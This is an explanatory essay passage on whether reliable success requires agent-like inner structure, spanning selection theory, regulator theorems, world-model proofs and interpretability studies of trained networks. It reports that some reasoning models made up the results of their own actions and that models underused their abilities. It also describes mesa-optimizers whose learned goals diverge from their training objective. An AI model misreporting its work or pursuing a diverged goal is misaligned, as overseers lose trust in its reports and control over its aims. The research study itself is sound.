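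Whether selection was already present depends on what selection requires. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives three conditions: things must copy themselves, vary, and differ in how well they do. Companies, for example, vary and go bankrupt, but they hardly evolve, because a successful company can't make a faithful copy of itself. The random programs also didn't copy themselves at first, although they varied and competed for space by overwriting one another, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call implicit competition.

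Some smaller pieces were copied too. The researchers tagged each of the roughly 8 million original bytes, and even in a soup where no replicator took over, the number of distinct tags fell to about 3 million as some bytes overwrote others. This could have been weak selection among bytes or chance. Once a whole program could copy itself, all three conditions held, and selection began though no one had specified a goal.

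The experiment therefore shows that optimization can begin without an earlier optimizer aiming at it. It isn't a counterexample to the claim about minds, because a program that copies itself is very far from being a mind. In later work, it took more selection to get replicators to do anything besides copy themselves. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups, each with its own formula to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that calculated its formula correctly became more likely to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself.

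Programs that could both copy themselves and solve formulas evolved from random bytes. The number of formulas solved fell when the first successful replicators spread, because they needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. It rose again once replicators that needed only a few bytes replaced them. Populations that worked on a single difficult formula in isolation made no progress, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded small improvements. Programs could solve the difficult formulas when they were able to interact occasionally with other groups and build on solutions to easier formulas. Even a little algebra required all of this, which supports the view that complicated abilities need a great deal of optimization.

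### Optimized things that aren't intelligent

Something can come from optimization without being intelligent. A random arrangement of a butterfly wing's atoms would almost never fly, so the wing scores very high in bits of optimization, but neither it nor a bottle cap can work out what to do about a new problem. Even something that responds to its surroundings may do none of the searching itself. Suppose an engineer tries hundreds of settings for a thermostat to find the one that keeps a house comfortable with the least fuel. The thermostat now works better, but it will keep the same setting even if its owner moves it to a colder house.

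By Chollet's definition, none of these things is intelligent, because none acquires new skills. The thermostat does surprisingly well on part of Yudkowsky's definition. If a room's temperature could be anywhere in a 32-degree range and the thermostat keeps it within one particular degree, it achieves 5 bits of optimization using very few resources. It fails the full definition because it can do this only for temperature.

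Legg and Hutter's formula assigns even the bottle cap a trace of intelligence, because doing nothing earns some reward in some simple environments and the formula sets no minimum score for counting as intelligent.

### Whether natural selection is intelligent

Natural selection is a harder case because it does the optimizing itself. The argument for calling it unintelligent is that it lacks foresight and learns very little from each attempt. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business in which the only feedback on millions of decisions is whether the business goes bankrupt. An animal's death similarly doesn't reveal which of its genes was at fault, so selection has to average over many lives, whereas a brain can learn from a single burn.

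Natural selection can also cycle. Yudkowsky points out that one version of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. While this continues, the population changes without improving, much like the victim of a money pump.

Natural selection could be called a weak intelligence because it succeeds at so many different things. It has produced wings, eyes, poisons and immune systems, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes it as a powerful optimizer that works across domains. It depends on actual consequences rather than on a theory, which can also be an advantage, since an engineer with a mistaken theory may pursue a bad design for years.

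Both sides can agree on these facts and still reach different verdicts, because they use different definitions.

| Definition | Is natural selection intelligent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Slightly, if offspring count as reward | It succeeds in many environments but responds slowly |
| Yudkowsky | Slightly | It is powerful and general but very wasteful |
| Wang | Perhaps, if a process can be an "agent" | It adapts with limited resources and no knowledge |
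| Chollet | Barely | It needs a huge amount of experience for each new skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It lacks most of the abilities of an educated adult |

A definition of intelligence that requires understanding would also exclude evolution, since nothing in the process represents the problems it solves. Yudkowsky calls evolution "stupid", but by his own definition this can mean only that it has very little intelligence for the resources it uses, not that it has none. That seems the fairest description for anyone who judges intelligence by results and resources used. It also fits his observation that human engineers are quickly catching up with natural selection.

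## Whether reliable success requires an agent's inner structure

Natural selection and engineers can both solve problems, but only engineers represent the problem, predict what would happen and choose between plans. It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of process led to a success. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* asks whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents, usually including some kind of search. If they must, reliable success is enough to show that a system plans. If not, a machine could bring about particular outcomes as well as a person does without any internal process that resembles planning.

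The giant lookup table seems to answer the question at once, because it behaves like a person and only retrieves stored responses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency who posed the question in 2019, doesn't accept the table as a direct counterexample. Perhaps nobody could fill it in without using something agent-like to find the right entries. A program that prints every possible table isn't a direct counterexample either, because something still has to pick out the one that works. In its long form, his conjecture is that whenever a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in at least one of these places:

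- the program itself
- the program's causal history
- the process that brought the program to someone's attention

Garrabrant compares this to the idea that correlation does imply causation. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, although neither causes the other. Similarly, the lookup table may exist because of something built like an agent, even though the table itself isn't.

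He mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the conjecture was both true and useful. For example, the conjecture becomes trivially true if "agent-like behaviour" means behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. He tentatively defined the architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

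### The digger wasp

Whether the digger wasp's success requires a search depends on what counts as one. She inspects her burrow before dragging her prey inside, which is presumably useful, but she repeats the inspection every time an experimenter moves the prey, so she doesn't seem to be working out whether another one is necessary. One of Garrabrant's readers asked him whether she therefore isn't an agent, or whether she is part of a larger agent that did its searching in the past. On the second view, natural selection did the searching by trying out many slightly different wasps, and the places where they lived served as the "world model" by determining which habits worked.

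On this view the conjecture still holds, because the architecture is in the wasp's causal history. But this uses the terms more loosely than usual. A world model normally lets a system predict an action's effects without taking it, whereas natural selection depended on wasps actually living or dying. The same reader pointed out that definitions this broad practically guarantee something like the conjecture. Any process that reliably reaches a particular outcome must have got information about that outcome from somewhere, and getting it could be called a search.

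Garrabrant replied that he probably did want his definition to cover evolution, but he suspected that evolution can't go much beyond wasp-like behaviour unless it produces creatures that optimize for themselves. A more useful question may be how flexible a creature's behaviour can be before the architecture has to be inside the creature. The strict reading of the claim about agents depends on the answer. On that reading, an intelligent thing must be an agent if the process that shaped it was not.

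### Looking for the structure inside

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) leaves out the causal history and asks what is inside the system. He wants a proof that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes more strongly.

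Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. It doesn't have to try every possible action. This part has to be largely separate from the rest, so that only problems go in and only plans come out. The world model is also a separate part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. A car's navigation device has roughly this design, with a map and a route finder that accepts any destination.

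Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. This excludes the theorems about utility functions, since a table of a consistent person's choices also satisfies their axioms. He also sets a high bar for disproof. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some interesting property. Wentworth does not take this to show that behaviour can't reveal structure, because real agents and their environments aren't arbitrary programs.

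His readers tried to find counterexamples. A nuclear bomb changes distant objects very reliably, but it leaves them in one of a huge number of disordered arrangements. A virus can make a whole population cough, and an automated attack on a security flaw can take over many computers, although neither the virus nor the attacking program plans anything. But these successes aren't robust, because people develop immunity or vaccines and programmers fix the flaw. An agent with a world model could then look for another way to succeed.

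A harder example is a computer that deploys simple robots to collect some resource. The robots don't plan and have no world model. Each day, the computer checks which of the previous day's robots did best and deploys more like them. The system as a whole improves, but its world model is as hard to locate as evolution's. The reader who proposed this example then imagined a faster version, in which the computer uses video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any set of instructions would work, and searches for instructions with good predictions. This version has an obvious world model and an obvious search, both added to speed up the same job.

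Another comment describes a planner that repeatedly samples possible worlds, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly towards what would work there. It never stores a best guess about the world, so modelling and planning aren't separate parts. The plan should end up the same as if the system had modelled the world first, though it will generally take more computation. If this is right, success alone can't guarantee Wentworth's structure, though success with little computation might.

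### Filtering out lookup tables

Description length is one kind of cost. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, uses it in a sketch of what a theorem might look like. He reserves the word "agent" for policies with agent-like structure, and his idea is to filter a large class of policies:

1. Run every policy in every one of a varied class of environments, for a certain number of steps.
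2. Score each policy's overall performance, and discard those that fall too far short of the ideal.
3. Discard every policy whose description is longer than some limit.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

Altair expects the minimum amount of agent structure to increase as the runs get longer, the required performance gets closer to the ideal, and the length limit gets tighter. Longer runs give agents time to outperform simple rules of thumb. Ideally, someone could calculate the minimum agent structure a neural network must contain from its number of parameters, how long it had run, and how well it had performed.

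The length limit excludes lookup tables because the number of rows they need grows exponentially with the length of the run, while a program that computes its responses doesn't have to grow this way. No ten-line program will do well in a varied world, so Altair sets the limit no lower than the length of an actual agent. Adding environments could also exclude tables, because a finite table will eventually lack a row for some history, while an agent may be able to generalize.

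The environments have to be varied even if there are no tables to exclude. Suppose every environment were a maze without loops, and the score depended only on whether a policy ever reached the end. A policy that always kept to the left wall would succeed every time. Because it is also short, it would pass every filter, but it has no map and makes no plans. It would stop working if some of the environments had locked doors, or if the task were sometimes to find an object in the middle of the maze.

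Altair says that this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", have no exact definition. He also says that some policies might perform perfectly without agent structure, and that he would find a proof of that equally exciting. The length limit doesn't exclude all such policies, since a short program could still be a collection of good tricks like the left-wall rule.

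Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed looking for results of this kind. A reviewer of the work has a more basic doubt about whether "agent" is the right category for every powerful system, and would rather ask what kinds of things a given optimization process produces, whether or not they are agents.

### The good regulator theorem

Researchers have proved more about one part of the structure, the world model. The oldest result is from Conant and Ashby (1970), who claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

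In their set-up, a system is in some state S, the regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator's task is to make Z as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy. Suppose a current pushes a boat one metre to the left, one metre to the right or not at all, and the helmsman can steer by the same amounts. If she always cancels the current, the boat stays on course and the entropy of Z is zero.

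Conant and Ashby prove that the best regulator, if it contains no unnecessary randomness, always responds to the same state in the same way. If it responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that led to the more common outcome. If both responses led to the same outcome, choosing between them at random would be unnecessary.

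They call this fixed rule a "model" of the system, but it can be trivial. Someone who wants a room to be equally dark in all weather can close the shutters and never look outside. The outcome is perfectly predictable and her response is the same whatever the weather, so her rule counts as a model of the weather under this definition. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer anything about that state.

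Many readers have complained about Conant and Ashby's paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen in mathematics. A comment on Wentworth's piece quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck because Conant and Ashby don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) notes that people still debate whether the paper proves what it claims.

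*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) extends the complaint to a related principle in control theory. Thobani argues that both results define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one. Virgo and colleagues point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem avoids this problem because it concerns the beliefs an observer can ascribe to a system, which need not correspond to any separate part of it.

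### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator only some evidence about the system's state, as if the helmsman could see ripples but not the current itself. He also changes the regulator's goal from making the outcome predictable to maximizing expected utility. The best regulator will then respond the same way to any two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities for the system's states, provided its responses don't vary unnecessarily. It acts exactly as if it calculated those probabilities and chose its response from them alone, though it need not do either internally.

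Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a similar result for a regulator that minimizes entropy. This is harder because the regulator's best choice for one piece of evidence depends on its choices for the others. For example, if a regulator makes a lamp red on every clear day and blue on every cloudy day, the colour is certain given the weather but still varies across all days. Harwood therefore compares whole policies. Choosing at random between two policies never gives a lower entropy than the better of the two, so the regulator has no reason to randomize.

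One of Harwood's readers objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling or learning anything, and that minimizing entropy doesn't determine which temperature to aim for. Harwood replied that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25 °C by letting the temperature range evenly from −25 °C to 75 °C, but a better one would keep it close to 25 °C. He also stresses that his theorem describes behaviour and doesn't reveal a regulator's internal structure.

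Wentworth's main repair concerns what a system stores. Suppose a forecaster studies the sky in the morning and writes herself a note. In the evening, she has to decide whether to accept a bet on tomorrow's rain, using only the note. If the odds are always even, the note has to record only whether rain is more likely than not. But if any odds are possible, a note that doesn't distinguish a 60% chance from 70% will sometimes lead her to the wrong decision, so it has to record the exact probability. If the note must also be as short as possible, it will leave out everything else, such as the shape of the clouds.

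Wentworth proves that a regulator must store a model in this sense under four conditions:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two batches, and the regulator has to keep some of the first until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose many different problems, so that any two different beliefs about the system call for different choices in at least one of them.

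The memory must then contain exactly the probabilities of the system's states, though it may store them in any code. This is a much better reason to speak of an internal model than Conant and Ashby gave. However, real systems make mistakes and store things they don't need. The theorem also doesn't specify how the rest of the regulator works. The forecaster could look up her decision in a table covering every combination of note and bet, so she would have a model but wouldn't need to search.

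### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach the opposite conclusion about agents that can pursue many different goals. They prove that anyone can work out how such an agent's environment behaves by asking the agent what it would do.

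Their world model is a set of estimates of how likely each state is to follow from each action in each state. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and it never changes over time.
- The agent sees the current state fully and doesn't choose at random.
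- A goal can be to reach certain states now, next or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

If the best possible chance of reaching a goal is 50%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, so its preferences don't have to satisfy any axioms.

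Suppose a robot is in front of a door that sometimes sticks, and an experimenter wants to know how often the door opens. She gives the robot an either-or goal. It can press a red or a blue button, and then it must push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chances by choosing the more likely alternative. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, each alternative has the following chance of success.

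| k | At most k openings (red) | More than k openings (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The experimenter tries each value of k and notes where the robot switches from blue to red. Here it switches at 7 out of 10, so she estimates that the door opens 70% of the time. She only needs to know which button the robot would press, so the robot never has to push the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because none of these choices is close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be less precise. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the complete world model.

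More pushes give a finer scale, but they also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and pressing the button adds another. Ten pushes therefore give a depth of 21. If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, it is at most about 0.0075, so reducing this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times the depth. An agent that fails often can still reveal a lot. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error at a depth of 10,001 is at most about 0.022.

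The bound is less useful for rare events. If the true probability p is 0.001, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 could be wrong by about 0.0047, nearly five times p. An agent can therefore be generally competent and still know almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience, then tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some of their tests.

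| Maximum depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with more experience. Increasing the depth beyond 50 helped very little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. These agents used explicit world models to plan. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover an existing model, but it isn't evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one.

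### Immediate goals and changing environments

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model of this kind. Suppose it has to light a lamp with its next action and can press either of two switches. If it presses the left one, an observer learns only that the left switch is at least as likely to work as the right. The left switch could have a 90% chance of working and the right a 10% chance, or both could have a 1% chance.

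Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent makes the best choice for every immediate goal, nobody can recover any of the environment's probabilities from its choices, even roughly. The actions might all have the same effects, making every choice equally good. If their effects differ, the agent has to choose the best action, but it doesn't have to know how much better that action is. Its choices reveal more when it is given either-or goals with several steps, because it then has to compare the chances of different results, much as the forecaster does when offered varied odds.

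Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result in 2024. An agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can make plans in that room knowing only that they go together. But to predict what will happen if someone unplugs the lamp, it has to know whether the fan gets its power through the lamp. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Kenton and colleagues also base their causal definition of agency on this ability to adapt.

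### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below 1/2. The method needs this limit. A robot that flips a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons will succeed half the time, because the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. A robot with a lower failure rate has to favour the likelier alternative when it is much likelier than the other.

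Random agents still reveal less. For p = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 pushes, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.12 for a random agent and 0.075 for a deterministic one. He thinks this is reasonable, since randomness often lets a program solve a problem with less understanding of it. For example, a simple randomized test can identify prime numbers, while the known efficient test without randomness relies on deeper mathematics.

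Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't fully see what state they are in. Oddly, this means that even if every state looks the same, a competent agent's choices must still reveal how the environment works. This is because the goals concern the true states and have no time limit. A robot that can't see the door can act at random until it has happened to push the door often enough, and may succeed without knowing it. Only the choice of which button to press at the start takes any knowledge.

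This makes the extension less impressive than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. Penalizing slowness might also make the result false. Wentworth wants a theorem that covers hidden states because the everyday world is full of them, but people usually have to notice in time whether they have succeeded.

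Another of Cifuentes's results is more clearly an improvement. The original either-or goals cover every possible order of successes and failures, or 1,024 sequences for ten pushes. He shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot should bet on three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but on one success over four failures in a row (24%). These two choices show that the probability is between about 28% and 32%. An agent therefore has to be competent at far fewer goals for its choices to reveal a world model, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

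### Whether the agent uses the model

The main objection is that an agent need not use a model that someone else can recover from its behaviour. A locksmith can work out the heights of a lock's pins from the notches in its key, but the key doesn't use a model of the pins to open the lock. Richens and colleagues accept this point. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

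Suppose a lookup table pairs every combination of history and goal with the best action. It meets the theorem's requirements perfectly, and an experimenter could extract an accurate world model from it. Yet no part of the table predicts anything or compares possible actions. By Wentworth's standard, the theorem is about behaviour and doesn't solve his problem.

Its defenders can reply that a system's choices depend on what is inside it, so if those choices reveal how the environment works, its internal state must contain that information in some form. Richens and colleagues use the same extraction procedure for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, and its only source of information is the agent's policy, so the procedure is not supplying the model itself. They contrast this with Savage's theorem, which might allow an observer to ascribe beliefs and utilities even to something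 that acts at random, whereas their procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities. This is a strong argument that an agent cannot be competent at many long tasks without information about how its world works.

In these theorems the experimenter supplies each goal and the agent only has to respond to it, so the argument does not show that the agent has goals of its own. It also does not prove that the agent searches. A robot might press the right button because it had calculated both chances, practised, or looked up the answer.

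The best argument that reliable success requires search combines these theorems with a limit on the system's size. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, a complete world model contains only 2,000 probabilities. But Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each goal once the goals were at all deep. A compact system that succeeds at all of them has to work out its answers from something much smaller, and it could do this with a world model and a planner. Nobody has proved that this is the only compact method, though, and the left-wall rule shows that a simple rule can sometimes replace planning. To find out whether a particular system searches, researchers have to examine its inner workings, as some have done with trained neural networks.

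## What trained networks have been found to contain

The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimizer. Researchers can read and change all of the trained network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they can inspect it far more closely than a brain. This makes trained networks a good test of whether reliable success requires an agent's inner structure. If it does, some trained networks should contain a search process that nobody programmed.

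In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described the possibility that a trained network could itself be an optimizer, before there was clear evidence for it. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it meets their structural definition of an optimizer, which requires an internal search and an explicit objective. They call the training procedure the base optimizer.

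The two optimizers can have different objectives. Suppose engineers train a program to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal works equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture.

### When training should favour a search

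Tic-tac-toe doesn't need a search, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce searches for tasks with many different situations, and they sketched the reason with a formula. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimization and has to prepare a network for N situations that each need a completely different response. Building in a search worth x bits uses up f(x) of the total. The rest goes into ready-made responses, and each situation gets an equal share:

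optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

x isn't divided by N, because the network can apply its whole search to any situation it meets. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and a search worth 10 bits requires 400.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without a search | Bits per situation with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Because real situations overlap, a rule that works in one will often help in another, so a network may need search less than the formula suggests.

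They thought other conditions would also make search more likely. One is a bias towards short programs, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Another is memory, since a search needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. Learning to predict people might also help, because people often plan, and a network that can reason about planning could reuse the same machinery for its own planning.

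Limits on computing time make training less likely to produce a network that searches through options, because ready-made rules run faster. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may not develop a search if a partly formed one is useless. In 2019, engineers used far more computing power to train most networks than to run them, so Hubinger and colleagues expected those networks to contain mostly well-tuned rules of thumb.

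### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization means working out an answer when the question comes up. A chess program does this when it compares possible moves in the current position. Amortized optimization means reusing the results of earlier optimization. A network that recognizes cats in photographs does this by applying weights found during training.

Direct optimization takes more computation each time but usually gives better results with more time. Amortized optimization is quick but depends on new cases being similar to those in training. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, a trained network suggests promising moves and a search examines them. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" adds that direct optimization can improve the data used for training. A mesa-optimizer is a special case in which the stored result of past optimization is itself a method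 for optimizing directly.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained on 250 million moves of this game. The network's designers gave it a memory and three rounds of internal computation per move, but no model of the game and no planning procedure. Earlier research had shown that such networks play better with extra computation time, which suggests planning but could have another explanation.

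Bush and colleagues say that a network plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They began with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and which way. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so they weren't just working out the moves from the board themselves.

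The predictions across the whole grid usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples a route changed after the first version proved impossible. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the plans they read from the network became more accurate predictions of what the network would do.

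They then tested whether the network used these plans. They made puzzles with a short and a long solution, where the network would normally take the short one. While it played, they added the internal pattern for "never step here" along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In other puzzles they did the same with the route of a box. The table shows how often the network then took the long solution, across 200 puzzles of each kind.

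| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour. Random patterns also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can steer the player away from it. The box results in the third layer are the most convincing because random patterns hardly ever worked there. The plans also became readable during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

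The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a bad route disappears. Bush and colleagues don't identify a part that compares routes or an explicit representation of the objective. The network therefore fits their definition of planning better than Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

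### Maps inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a similar task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It always made an optimal move when there were no walls, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias toward one direction.

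Useless keys distracted the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

They also used probes to reconstruct the map inside the model. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to predict.

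A move that looks like a mistake might make sense on the model's own blurred map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some of the matches could be luck, because in grids with few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The share was highest in those grids and fell to 37.4% in mazes. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall, since about 87% of them were optimal there, compared with 82.5% on the recovered map.

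Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, it got the first move right 66% of the time. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning. Guessing each move at random would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low standard because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

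Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing some of its internal activity with activity it produced on a grid where the goal or the player was somewhere else. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The behaviour changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the positions where the model had read the grid or just before it gave its move. The model clearly contains information about the grid, as the theorems about world models would suggest for a competent agent, but it is unclear whether it uses the map that the probes found.

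### Unused ability

A system might also represent its goal accurately and make little effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing a model's result with what the model could have achieved:

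goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. Suppose the model's skill at measuring should allow it to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

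To estimate what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. For the tower-building task, they asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models in March and April 2025 on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random distractions or actions that went wrong.

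Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model measured each block fewer times when measurement was part of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short.

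The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the models and not only the tasks. But a model might score low because its developers trained it to give short answers, and it puts brevity ahead of building the tower. It might also have trouble combining the parts of a task, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The tests excluded models trained to reason at length, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models.

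### World models, search and goals

These experiments provide evidence about different parts of an agent's structure, and a network could have one part without the others.

| Study | World model | Search | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The network predicts the effects of its moves, but may have no separate model | Strong evidence of planning that affects behaviour | The plans lead to the targets, but nobody located a stored objective |
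| Arghal and colleagues | A rough map is readable, but its use is unproven | Some information about future moves, which could come from rules of thumb | The goal's location is readable, and irrelevant keys compete with it |
| Everitt and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested directly | Models pursue a goal from their instructions, often without full effort |

The researchers or the training procedure set the goals in all three experiments. None of the experiments tested whether a network had acquired a different goal, like that of the program that looks for red things.

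### Language models as tables of circuits

A March 2026 forum post, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, argues that language models can be very capable with little search. In 2019, its writer would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but didn't see this in the models of early 2026. The post allows that this behavior might still appear by the end of 2026 or in the following five years.

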